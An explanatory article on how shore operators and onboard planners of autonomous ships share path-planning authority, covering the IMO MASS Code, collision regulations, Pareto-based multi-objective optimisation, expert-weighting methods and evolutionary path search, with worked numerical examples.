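# Dividing path-planning decisions between shore operators and autonomous ships with multi-objective optimisation

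## Remotely supervised ships and the planning problem

The official term for an autonomous ship is maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. In 2018 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defined it as a ship which "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". This definition covers both a container ship whose software only advises the officer on watch and a vessel with nobody aboard. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* treats autonomous and unmanned as separate properties: an unmanned ship has no crew, and it needs some autonomy for the times when it loses contact with the shore.

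The people ashore work in a remote operations centre, which older papers call a shore control centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) models a control station there as three components: software that exchanges data with the ship, an interface of displays, alarms and controls, and a human, here called the shore operator. Everything the operator knows about the ship comes through the software and the interface. The ship and the centre usually communicate by satellite on the open sea, with radio or 5G networks supplementing the link near the coast.

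A few such ships exist. In *Review of Ship Behavior Characteristics in Mixed Waterborne Traffic*, Tang, Mou and colleagues (2022) mention the *Maxlimer*, an uncrewed vessel that the British company SEA-KIT commanded by satellite during a 22-day mission in 2020, and the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship that began its maiden voyage in November 2021 and is eventually meant to become fully autonomous.

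### Degrees of autonomy and modes of control

Along with its definition, IMO set out four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship, with automated processes and decision support to help them.
2. People at another location control the ship, and seafarers are on board.
3. People at another location control the ship, and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship's own operating system makes the decisions and determines the actions.

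IMO did not mean the list as a ranking and noted that a ship could operate at more than one degree in a single voyage. According to *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, 2025), ships of the first degree are already in service, while most current development aims at the second and third.

The degrees are a poor guide to authority, meaning the power to decide which path the ship follows at a given moment. Under IMO's wording for the third degree, people ashore control the ship, while Xiang and colleagues say that shore operators at this degree monitor the ship and step in when necessary. People usually keep watch from shore at the fourth degree too, so a ship that steers itself while an operator watches could fit either degree. The MASS Code, IMO's non-mandatory safety code of 2026, uses "modes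 of operation" that the ship's documents must specify for each function.

For dividing up decisions, the more useful distinction is between remote supervision and remote control. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), the operator monitors the ship and intervenes only when needed under remote supervision, but steers it in real time under remote control. The technical specification ISO/TS 23860, as Neurohr and colleagues summarise it, includes "tactical control" between monitoring and direct control. In this mode, the operator influences the automation's choice of route or speed and leaves the steering to the software. The remaining mode, strategic control, concerns instructions to a whole fleet. A ship might go through monitoring, tactical control and direct control during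 a single approach to a difficult harbour.

Zhang and colleagues also trace what happens when something goes wrong under supervision. An alarm sounds or the operator notices a problem. The system gets a fixed time to work out a solution. If it produces one, the operator accepts or overrides it, and if it produces none, the operator has to devise a plan. Five outcomes are possible:

- the system detects the hazard and the operator approves its solution;
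- the system detects the hazard and the operator rejects its solution;
- the system detects the hazard and has no solution to offer;
- only the operator detects the hazard;
- nobody does.

The first two depend on software that can produce paths worth showing to a person.

### Three layers of planning

That software, the onboard planner, usually works in layers, because a ship has hours to settle its route but sometimes only moments to avoid a collision. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear example. An ASV is an autonomous surface vehicle, and the COLREGs are the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which specify who gives way and how.

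The top layer plans the voyage route. It searches a grid for the shortest path around fixed obstacles, assigns times along that path by assuming a constant speed, and then adjusts the path and speed to save energy. Since it needs only fixed information, it can run before departure, and a person can check the result without time pressure.

The middle layer plans a local trajectory meant to keep the ship on its planned route while avoiding moving ships as the COLREGs prescribe. It uses model predictive control, in which the software predicts the ship's motion over a limited period, optimises the manoeuvre for that period, and repeats the calculation at regular intervals as the traffic changes.

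The bottom layer chooses an evasive manoeuvre by comparing a finite set of candidates. This method is cruder than the middle layer's but numerically more reliable. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) gives three reasons for this layer: other vessels turn suddenly, sensors detect some of them late, and the middle layer sometimes fails to find a feasible trajectory in time.

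Eriksen and colleagues ran the three layers together in three simulated scenarios, some with vessels that ignored the COLREGs, and the system avoided collision in all of them. Three simulations can demonstrate the system but are too few to test it thoroughly. The modelled craft was also a fast boat capable of 18 metres per second, and a loaded cargo ship responds far more slowly.

The lighting rules in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, which prints the COLREGs in full, give a rough idea of how long each planning layer leaves for a person to take part. A ship of 50 metres or more must carry a masthead light visible at 6 nautical miles and sidelights visible at 3. If two such ships meet head-on at night at 15 knots each, they close at 30 knots and would collide 12 minutes after the masthead lights come into view at their minimum range, or 6 minutes after the sidelights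 do. Radar gives earlier warning, but a ship must also start its turn well before the last minute. In the time that remains, a shore operator has to notice the alarm, understand the traffic, decide, and get a command to the ship. A change to the voyage route can nearly always wait for these steps and a change to the local trajectory often can, but an evasive manoeuvre mostly cannot unless the operator was already watching.

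### The collision regulations and measures of closeness

The COLREGs sort encounters between power-driven ships in sight of one another into three kinds. Ships meeting on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard and pass port to port. A ship coming up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam is overtaking and must keep clear. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way ship. It must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other ship, which is the stand-on ship and holds its course and speed.

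Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Eriksen and colleagues get this behaviour by combining two layers. The middle layer makes the boat stand on, and the bottom layer, which has smaller safety margins and no stand-on requirement, turns the boat if the other vessel comes close enough.

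The regulations are hard to program because they contain so few numbers. Avoiding action must come "in ample time", be large enough for the other ship to notice, and result in passing at a "safe distance". The text does not define "nearly reciprocal" courses; Eriksen and colleagues use court decisions to set the limit at about 6 degrees either side of directly opposite. Rule 2 also permits ships to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. An officer on the bridge settles all this by judgement, but for an onboard planner, someone has to choose the numbers in advance.

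Planners commonly use a ship domain, a region around a vessel that other vessels should stay out of. Designers often make the region larger for manoeuvres that break the COLREGs, so that the planner tends to prefer lawful ones. Eriksen and colleagues like this method's simplicity, since it handles several rules at once without explicit logic, but they object that it does not strictly enforce the rules. A planner can still choose an unlawful manoeuvre if it keeps far enough from the other ship.

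The other standard measures are the distance and the time to the closest point of approach, DCPA and TCPA for short. Both assume that the two ships hold course and speed. Let p be the other ship's position relative to one's own and v its relative velocity. Then

TCPA = −(p · v) / |v|²

DCPA = |p + v × TCPA|

For example, suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship 3 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of it is heading west at the same speed. Then p = (3, 4) and v = (−12, −12), which gives a TCPA of 84/288 of an hour, or 17.5 minutes, and a DCPA of about 0.7 nautical miles. The northbound ship has the other to starboard and must give way if there is a risk of collision. Whether 0.7 nautical miles counts as a risk depends on a threshold, which is another number somebody has to choose. If the westbound ship turns, the TCPA and DCPA both change immediately.

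Planners often combine such measures into one risk score. Tang and colleagues review how researchers express collision risk and find that numerical indices are easier to feed into a ship's control system, while graphical displays convey the danger more intuitively. A supervised ship probably needs both, since software and a person have to judge the same encounter.

### Too little supervision and too much

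The case for full autonomy rests largely on human error, to which Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier estimates, attribute 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. These figures leave out the accidents that people prevented, so they cannot show how a ship would fare without human help. Automation can also fail when sensors drift or other vessels behave unpredictably, and it cannot handle some berths. IMO's MASS Code, annexed to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires the allocation of functions to reflect the understanding that operation without any human interaction "has limitations". It also requires that operators have "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge.

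The opposite policy, calling the shore whenever the planner is uncertain, uses up the operators' time. Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept" in which one operator watches up to six ships in quiet open water and gives each about ten minutes an hour, so six ships fill the hour. If one ship then needs fifteen minutes of close attention, at least one other misses its check. Even this may be optimistic, because according to the same review, operators using current interfaces have difficulty monitoring even a single uncrewed ship effectively.

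Calling the shore operator more often does not guarantee better decisions. An operator who has been watching passively may be slow to grasp the situation, and their actions depend on what they can see. Zhang and colleagues report a bridge-simulator experiment in which an operator had only radar in one run and radar plus a camera with a limited field of view in the other. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was a more conservative and safer manoeuvre, and said afterwards that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The experiment was small, but it suggests that calling the shore will not resolve every difficulty.

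Involving a shore operator is worth the time it takes in some situations but not in others, and a planner has to account for that time to identify which.

### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto set

Multi-objective optimisation can include that cost in the calculation. An objective is a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as delay. A constraint is a limit that no acceptable path may break, such as a minimum water depth. With several objectives, usually no path is best on all of them, so the method looks for good compromises.

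When lower scores are better on every objective, path x dominates path y if x scores no higher than y on any objective and lower on at least one. The Pareto set consists of the permitted paths that no other permitted path dominates. Switching between paths in this set can improve one objective only by worsening another.

In a hypothetical example, an onboard planner finds four routes past a group of fishing boats and scores each on a collision-risk index, delay, and the minutes of attention it would need from the shore operator.

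| Path | Risk index | Delay (minutes) | Operator time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 14 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0.12 | 5 | 15 |
| D | 0.22 | 8 | 5 |

B is better than D on all three objectives, so it dominates D and rules it out. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three paths form the Pareto set. A is the safest and needs the least operator attention, but it is slow. C is quick and nearly as safe, but it needs a quarter of an hour of an operator's attention. B is fairly quick and needs little supervision, but its risk is twice that of A.

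Without the last column, C dominates B because it has both a lower risk and a shorter delay, and the set shrinks to A and C. B was worth considering only because operator time was also being minimised. Constraints can change the outcome just as much. If the operator has only three minutes to spare, A is the only path left. If company policy forbids a risk index above 0.15, B is excluded however busy the operator is.

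The optimisation produces a Pareto set but does not determine which path in it to take. A person must decide whether eight minutes of delay are worth a reduction of 0.10 in the risk index, either at the time or by fixing weights beforehand.

People and software can divide authority over this encounter at five points. First, before the voyage, the owner and the regulator can settle which waters and traffic the ship may handle alone, and so whether it may pass the fishing boats unsupervised. Second, a designer sets the planner's objectives and decides whether to count operator time, which determines whether path B remains an option. Third, either the operator or the planner chooses among paths A, B and C. Fourth, a rule or a person determines who controls the ship as it passes the boats, and when that changes. Fifth, the operator and the planner may both send rudder commands at once, in which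 case a formula has to combine them.

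## What is settled before the voyage: rules and expert rankings

An onboard planner searches only among the paths and control modes it has been permitted to use. For a merchant ship, the flag state, which is the country where the owner registers the ship, grants that permission. Flag states can now work from a common text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The owner also has to decide how much autonomy to order, and some researchers try to inform that decision by polling experts and combining their answers.

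### The MASS Code and its timetable

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is non-mandatory, so nearly every provision uses the word "should". It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, and IMO also invites governments to apply it to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. The Code applies function by function, so a fully crewed ship can come under it if software handles even one task, such as collision avoidance.

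Binding rules are some years off. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the safety committee was next due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase" in which governments try out the Code. IMO intends to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The Code's standard throughout is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". IMO gives no figure for this, such as an acceptable collision rate or a minimum passing distance. Applicants for approval have to agree the evaluation criteria with the flag state, so a designer has to argue for the risk limit given to an optimiser. The lack of a set figure leaves room for future technology, but two flag states could accept quite different limits for the same ship.

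### Modes, the master and the shore

In the Code, a mode of operation describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. For each mode, the ship's documents should identify who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where they are. The criteria for changing mode during a voyage belong in the concept of operations, a document that describes how the ship will work. The flag state assesses this document before approving the ship.

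Suppose a handover rule requires the planner to call the shore whenever its risk index exceeds 0.15. Under the Code, that threshold looks more like part of the approved concept than a setting for engineers to adjust after a few voyages. IMO expects the owner to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when that concept changes.

Every ship should have one human master responsible for it at any given time, even when software makes all the decisions. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if other people are. The master may change during a voyage, provided each new one has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

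The master's role differs between the layers of planning. Neither the navigation system nor a remote operator's equipment should use or modify a voyage plan that the master has not approved. For collision avoidance, IMO includes no approval step, but the action has to be timely, rest on an assessment of the risk, and avoid creating another intolerable danger. Between these two layers, the ship should follow its planned route within predefined deviation limits, and the system should alert the master if circumstances call for departing from the plan.

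Those limits effectively divide authority, because the planner can choose a path inside the corridor but needs a person's agreement to go outside it. A wide corridor gives the optimiser more candidate paths and shore operators fewer calls, but it also lets the ship move further from a route that a person has checked. The owner can set the width before departure, when there is time to think about it.

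The Code also covers taking control away from the software. An override should be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate, although an override from the shore can be no faster than the link that carries it. When control passes between locations, both should show which one has it, the ship should never be without control, and two locations should not be able to control the ship at once. That last condition seems to conflict with designs that blend an operator's steering commands with the planner's. IMO probably had two competing control stations in mind, but a designer of blended steering would still have to persuade the flag state that the condition is met.

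### The operational envelope and fallback

The operational envelope sets out what the ship can do and under what conditions. IMO includes in it the area of operation, traffic, communication coverage, weather and the limits of each mode. It also covers how tasks are divided between people and software, so a ship in permitted waters but in the wrong control mode is outside the envelope.

Each automated system has its own, narrower set of working conditions, which the Code calls its operational design domain. A system can leave its domain while the ship as a whole stays within the envelope. The Code's scheme then has four stages, shown here for a hypothetical coastal ship:

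| Situation | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The weather is clear and all equipment works | The voyage continues |
| Degraded state | Fog blinds the cameras, but the envelope allows navigation by radar at reduced speed | The voyage continues within the envelope |
| Fallback state | The radar fails too, and the ship can no longer stay within the envelope | The ship carries out a predefined response, such as holding position, and notifies its operators |
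| Beyond fallback | A current carries the ship towards a shoal | A contingency plan begins |

A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk. Holding position, for example, may be safe in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel with traffic astern. IMO therefore allows for several fallback states and expects more than one to be available at any time where the risk assessment requires it. Anchors should also work remotely or automatically, since there may be nobody aboard to release them by hand.

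The envelope sets the constraints of the optimisation, so a planner may not exceed its wind limit, even slightly, to arrive earlier. Fallback applies when no path satisfies the constraints.

The Code does not set the numbers here either. Its guidance gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as an example of a traffic limit, so somebody still has to choose X, and six miles is a short distance when two ships are meeting head-on. Such a limit also depends on the ship counting the traffic correctly. IMO expects each automated system to detect whether it is still within its design domain, but if a faulty radar misses three fishing boats, the measured traffic density will still look acceptable.

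### A bridge left empty only in quiet water

A concept study for a large ore carrier shows how an owner might fill in such numbers. ABS, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, announced the study in June 2026 with the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation-software company Avikus (ABS, 2026). Under the concept, which they call a "conditional unmanned bridge", the crew may leave the bridge empty only during deep-sea passages when defined low-risk conditions hold.

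The ship is a 325,000-tonne carrier that spends much of its time in the open ocean. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* adds that the partners are considering an unmanned bridge for light traffic and think it could reduce labour hours and improve safety. Polaris intends to use operating data from its own ships, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. The partners have not yet published this boundary. Avikus will specify the navigation system, the shipyard will work out changes to the ship, and ABS will review safety and look for conflicts with current regulations.

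The officer's response time determines how early the system must detect danger. Suppose an officer needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the traffic, and the ship needs another 10 to turn clear. If an oncoming ship is closing at 30 knots, the alarm must sound while that ship is at least 10 nautical miles away. If the officer needs 20 minutes, the distance becomes 15 miles. If the sensors could not reliably detect other vessels at that range, the bridge could not be left empty, however good the planner's evasive manoeuvres were in simulation.

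Here the person who takes over is on board and can look out of the window. A shore operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but may be busy with another ship and sees only the data sent over the link. A boundary that Polaris derives from its crews would therefore need new measurements before anyone applied it to remote supervision.

### Certifying a remote operations centre

Under the Code, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The accompanying record lists restrictions on the centre and the quality of its connection to the ship. IMO also expects a separate safe-manning document for each ship, plus an overall plan where a centre operates several. Approval for one ship may need review when the centre takes on a second, since the same people may have to divide their attention.

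A centre with ten ships therefore needs ten certificates, and much of the safety analysis behind them would overlap. Neurohr and colleagues propose a shared hazard database so that analysts don't have to start from scratch each time. An analyst studying one pairing of ship and centre would record its hazards, their causes and the measures against them, remove the details specific to that pairing, and add the results to the database for analysts on the next project to use and extend.

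The database would sort the sources of hazard into four groups:

- data communication, such as a disturbed channel with no backup;
- the human–machine interface, such as a failed display;
- the human operator, including mistakes, missing skills and misread data;
- shortcomings of a system that works as designed, such as a screen so cluttered that the operator overlooks a warning.

The last group takes its name, "safety of the intended functionality", from car-safety standards. It is especially relevant to remote operation because an operator can make a bad decision even when every component is working, for instance if a display shows old data without making clear how old they are.

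Neurohr and colleagues use the example of a port entry in which the automation brings the ship towards a difficult berth and the shore operator supports it through tactical or direct control. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control, is one way to find the hazards. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, identifies commands that would be unsafe, and works out what might cause each one. In the port example, one unsafe command might be a takeover that comes too late to slow the ship. Its causes could include a delayed alarm, a frozen image or an operator who believed the automation still had control.

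The researchers used expert judgement to compare 15 hazard analysis methods. Most methods designed for technical faults cover human error only with extensions, while most designed for human error do not cover technical faults. The researchers recommend either using an extended general method such as STPA or combining a technical method with one for human factors. They assessed only whether each method covers a group of hazards, not how well.

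The proposal is sensible, but the database is still empty, and nobody has measured how much work it would save. The model behind it also includes only one control station and one ship, so it would have to be expanded to cover hazards that arise when an operator divides attention between ships or when one station hands a ship over to another. These are among the hazards that matter most when a centre adds another ship.

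### How the Best–Worst Method turns opinions into weights

The rules allow many divisions of work between ship and shore, so an owner still has to choose one. *Autonomous ships for container shipping in the Arctic routes* (Munim, Saha and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a multi-criteria decision. For the study, experts judged four types of container ship: fully autonomous, semi-autonomous (controlled from the shore), platooning (a lead ship guides several followers), and conventional.

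They used the Best–Worst Method, which the researcher Jafar Rezaei developed to reduce the number of comparisons an expert has to make. It works as follows:

1. The researchers list the alternatives and the criteria.
2. Each expert names the most important criterion, B, and the least important, W. "Best" and "worst" refer to importance here.
3. The expert compares B with every criterion j on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (absolutely more important). The answer is a_Bj.
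4. The expert compares every criterion j with W on the same scale. The answer is a_jW.
5. Software finds the weights w_j that best fit the answers.
6. The expert rates every alternative on every criterion, and the software combines the ratings with the weights.

With eight criteria, this takes 13 distinct comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 28. The fifth step solves a small optimisation problem:

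minimise ξ, subject to

|w_B − a_Bj w_j| ≤ ξ for every j

|w_j − a_jW w_W| ≤ ξ for every j

Σ w_j = 1, and w_j ≥ 0 for every j

If an expert considers criterion B three times as important as another, B's weight should be three times as large. The software chooses the weights that minimise ξ, the largest mismatch between the weights and the expert's answers.

ξ also measures how consistent an expert's answers are. Suppose an expert rates navigation as twice as important as operating cost and six times as important as the legal framework. If the expert also rates operating cost as three times as important as the legal framework, the answers are consistent, because 2 × 3 = 6. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then fit exactly, and ξ is 0. If the expert says five times instead, the answers are inconsistent, because 2 × 5 = 10, not 6. The best weights are then about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, and ξ rises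 to 0.08. Munim and colleagues accepted values of ξ up to 0.459 for eight criteria. The values they obtained averaged 0.122, and the highest was 0.283.

For the sixth step, let x_ij be the expert's rating of ship type i on criterion j. The software divides it by the highest rating that any ship type received on that criterion, multiplies by the weight, and adds up the results:

Z_i = Σ w_j × (x_ij / highest rating on criterion j)

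### The Arctic ranking

Munim and colleagues sent their survey to 58 people and got 16 usable responses, half from 2019 and half from 2021. Eleven of the respondents worked in Norway. Their fields included ship design, marine technology and supply chains, but none listed navigation or remote operation as their expertise. The researchers argue that the quality of respondents matters more than their number in this type of study, and that most published studies of this type use four to ten. That is a reasonable defence of the sample size, but it makes the choice of respondents more important.

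| Criterion | Average weight | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses | 0.182 | 0.059–0.447 |
| Environmental protection | 0.145 | 0.059–0.310 |
| Navigation in harsh weather and complex areas | 0.134 | 0.033–0.362 |
| Capital expenses | 0.124 | 0.030–0.243 |
| Search and rescue | 0.119 | 0.038–0.325 |
| Geopolitics | 0.118 | 0.013–0.403 |
| Legal framework | 0.094 | 0.031–0.215 |
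| Ship–shore and ship–ship communication | 0.084 | 0.023–0.147 |

The averages don't show how much the experts disagreed. One expert gave geopolitics about thirty times the weight that another did. Seven of the sixteen named operating expenses as the most important criterion, and none named communication.

| Ship type | Average score | Experts who scored it highest |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.935 | 8 |
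| Semi-autonomous, controlled from shore | 0.813 | 4 |
| Platooning | 0.794 | 1 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.719 | 3 |

The experts ranked the conventional ship first. Among the three autonomous types, the shore-controlled ship ranked highest, narrowly ahead of platooning. Munim and colleagues suggest that the experts may have preferred the conventional ship because it already exists and works.

The paper describes its rating scale as running from 1, "extremely competitive", to 9, "not competitive at all", yet it treats high scores as good. Taken literally, the scale would reverse the ranking and put the fully autonomous ship first. A misprint seems more likely, because conventional ships score highest on capital expenses and the legal framework, and the shore-controlled ship scores highest on operating expenses, as one would expect if high ratings were good.

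The other problem is the arithmetic. The weights add up to 1 and no adjusted rating can exceed 1, so no ship type should score above 1. But nine of the sixteen experts have at least one score above 1, and one score reaches 1.472. The numbers are consistent with a spreadsheet error in which the legal and geopolitical ratings were multiplied by the weight for environmental protection instead of their own. Rescaling those two criteria to their proper average weights gives roughly 0.86 for the conventional ship, 0.76 for the shore-controlled one, 0.74 for platooning and 0.68 for the fully autonomous ship. The order probably stays the same, but the exact scores are unreliable.

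The researchers tested their ranking by repeating the calculation with another way of adjusting the ratings, and by recalculating it as they increased the number of experts from eight to sixteen. The order stayed the same each time. These tests check the choice of formula and the sample size, but would not reveal a reversed scale or a misplaced weight.

### What the scores measure

Even if the arithmetic were flawless, the ranking would describe experts' opinions about types of ship. The consistency check tests only whether an expert's comparisons contradict each other, so an expert who is wrong about how ships behave in ice can still get a perfect score.

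Adjusting the ratings also removes their absolute level. One expert gave all four ship types a 3 for navigation in harsh weather. Dividing by the highest rating turned each 3 into a 1, and would have done the same to four ratings of 9. The final score therefore shows only how the alternatives compare, not whether any of them is safe enough to sail.

Adding up weighted scores also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for capital and operating expenses, since both are money. It is harder to defend for communication, the criterion with the lowest average weight. Munim and colleagues note that geostationary satellites become less reliable beyond 72 degrees north and unreliable beyond 75. If a remotely controlled ship loses its link there, nobody is steering it, and low operating costs do not make up for that. The MASS Code takes a better approach for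 this purpose by treating communication coverage as part of the operational envelope, which limits where a control mode may operate.

The categories are also too broad to use for dividing authority between operator and ship. In the study, a shore-controlled ship may have some crew or none, and its operator may steer it or only oversee it. A real ship may also change control mode during a voyage, but it has only one label in the ranking.

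Polling experts still makes sense for questions that have no measurable answer, such as how much weight a company should give to political risk or the state of the law. An owner could also use the wide ranges in the weights to decide which assumptions to examine before ordering a ship. But comparing two ways past a group of fishing boats requires the boats' positions, the ship's turning ability and the operator's response time, none of which is among the eight criteria.

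## Generating candidate paths: objectives, constraints and search

The onboard planner has to produce candidate paths, such as two ways past a group of fishing boats, before anyone can compare them. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of how to explain evasive manoeuvres to human supervisors, the planner looks for paths that are safe, lawful, close to the planned route and predictable to other ships. A designer has to turn each requirement into numbers, which determine the paths an operator can later choose from.

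### Describing a path in numbers

A general description of a path lists waypoints, which are positions the ship steers for in turn, with a speed for each leg:

path = (x₁, y₁, v₁), (x₂, y₂, v₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ, vₙ)

With ten waypoints, the computer has to choose 30 numbers, so designers of collision-avoidance planners often describe paths more compactly. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Collision Avoidance Path Planning in Restricted Waters* (Gu, Rong and colleagues, 2022) uses two numbers: a new heading and how long the boat holds it before steering straight for its destination. *Framework of an Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation Method for Planning a Safe Trajectory* (Szłapczyński and Ghaemi, 2019) uses a sequence of course changes and their start times. By default, each course change is either zero or between 15 and 60 degrees to either side, in steps of 5. That makes 21 options, so three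 course changes give 9,261 combinations, without counting differences in timing.

Neither description includes a change of speed, so the candidates offer a shore operator only turns, even if the operator would prefer to slow down. Yet Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid collision or to gain time to assess the situation.

### Scoring a path

Gu and colleagues score each path x on safety, distance and smoothness. Their safety score uses the distance and time to the closest point of approach, DCPA and TCPA, and a minimum passing distance d_min:

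f(x) = d_min − DCPA(x), if DCPA(x) ≥ d_min

f(x) = e^(a × (d_min − DCPA(x)) / TCPA(x)) − 1, otherwise

A lower score is safer, and a is a scaling constant. The score falls steadily as the gap between the ships widens beyond the minimum distance. If the gap is smaller than that minimum, the score rises exponentially as the gap narrows, and it rises faster if the other ship is also close in time.

For the other two scores, let θ be the old heading, θ′ the new one, v the speed and t the time on the new heading. The straight-line distance to the destination is L at the start of the manoeuvre and M at the new waypoint. Then

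distance: h(x) = vt + M

smoothness: g(x) = (θ′ − θ) + arctan[vt sin(θ′ − θ) / (L − vt cos(θ′ − θ))]

Suppose a boat travelling at 5 metres per second is 3,000 metres from its destination and holds a new heading for 200 seconds. The delay is the extra distance divided by the speed.

| Turn | Distance | Smoothness score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 3,192 m | 43° | 38 s |
| 60° | 3,646 m | 79° | 129 s |

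The larger turn would usually leave more room for an oncoming vessel, so the planner has to weigh the scores against each other.

Over a whole voyage, wind and waves matter more than single turns. *Improved Whale Optimization Algorithm for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) uses

voyage time = distance / actual speed

fuel = consumption rate × engine power × voyage time

The actual speed is the calm-water speed minus a loss that depends on the wind's strength and angle, the hull and the load. For example, a ship covers 300 nautical miles in 20 hours at 15 knots. If its engine delivers 8,000 kilowatts and burns 0.18 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it uses 28.8 tonnes of fuel. If the weather cuts its speed by 5 per cent at the same power, the voyage takes about an hour longer and uses 30.3 tonnes.

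"Risk" means quite different things in these models. The whale-optimisation paper bases its safety score on the angle of the wind. In *Ship Weather Routing Featuring w-MOEA/D and Uncertainty Handling*, Szlapczynski, Szlapczynska and Vettor combine seasickness, rolling, slamming, water on deck and the propeller coming out of the water in theirs. Neither score includes collisions, so an operator who sees a low risk figure beside a route needs to know which risk it measures.

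### One cycle of an evolutionary search

A computer can test nearly every combination of one heading and one duration, but not every sequence of waypoints. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of paths and improves it over many generations. A typical version works as follows:

1. The program creates some initial paths, perhaps a hundred, at random or by varying the planned route.
2. It checks each path against the chart and the predicted traffic, calculates the objectives, and repairs, penalises or discards paths that break a constraint.
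3. It sorts the paths by dominance. Paths that no other path dominates form the first front. The program sets these aside, finds the undominated paths among the rest, and so on. With the four routes past the fishing boats, A, B and C make up the first front and D the second, because B dominates D.
4. It keeps the best fronts. If only part of a front fits, it prefers paths whose scores differ most from their neighbours', so that the survivors do not all represent the same compromise.
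5. It makes new paths from the survivors. Crossover joins the beginning of one path to the end of another, and mutation makes a small change, such as turning a 30-degree course change into 35 degrees.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new paths and the survivors, and stops when time runs out, when it reaches a set number of generations or when the first front no longer improves.

The final first front approximates the Pareto set. It should contain balanced compromises and, as Szlapczynska points out in *Multiobjective Weather Routing with Customised Criteria and Constraints*, the best route on each single criterion. The search is not guaranteed to find every good path, and an operator cannot tell whether a path is absent because the program missed it or because it does not exist.

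Particle-swarm search, which Gu and colleagues use, has no fronts, crossover or selection of survivors. Each candidate path is a particle that moves through the space of possible paths. It is drawn towards the best path it has found itself, p, and the best path the swarm has found, b. For a particle at x whose last step was u,

new step = λ × [u + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(b − x)]

new position = x + new step

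Here c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The factor λ shrinks the steps so that the swarm settles. If c₁ and c₂ are both 2.05, a common choice, λ is about 0.73. Suppose a particle represents a 50-degree turn and has zero velocity, its own best turn so far is 40 degrees, and the swarm's best is 25. If both random numbers are 0.5, the particle moves to about 24 degrees.

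Gu and colleagues run 40 particles for up to 150 generations, which requires at most about 6,000 path evaluations. In their comparison, this version converged faster than ordinary particle-swarm search, a genetic algorithm and a third evolutionary method. They use it to find a single best path, although particle swarms can also search for a Pareto set.

### What a weighted sum hides

To define "best", Gu and colleagues add up the three scores:

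minimise w_f f(x) + w_g g(x) + w_h h(x)

The reference weights are 0.45 for safety, 0.04 for smoothness and 0.51 for distance. They give the three objectives equal influence because the typical smoothness score is about 20, while the other two are below 2. An operator who doesn't know these scales could easily conclude that smoothness barely matters.

For waves of 2.5 to 4 metres, the researchers triple the smoothness weight to 0.12, because sharp turns are dangerous in rough water. In a simulated head-on encounter, prioritising smoothness produced the smallest turn and the worst safety score of the three settings they compared. Equal weighting produced the best safety score and the longest path. Prioritising smoothness may well be sensible in a storm, but a person who receives only the finished path cannot see how much the gentler turn reduced clearance.

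Some paths cannot win under any weights. Suppose a ship can pass an anchorage on three sides:

| Route | Risk index × 100 | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 12 |
| Middle | 16 | 7 |
| South | 20 | 2 |

None of the three routes dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto set. Suppose a weighted sum gives risk a weight of w and delay a weight of 1 − w. The middle route then beats the northern one only when w is below 0.45, and beats the southern one only when w is above 0.56. No value of w meets both conditions, so a weighted sum will always select the northern or southern route. But if the ship has to arrive within 10 minutes of schedule and company policy limits the risk index to 18, only the middle route is acceptable.

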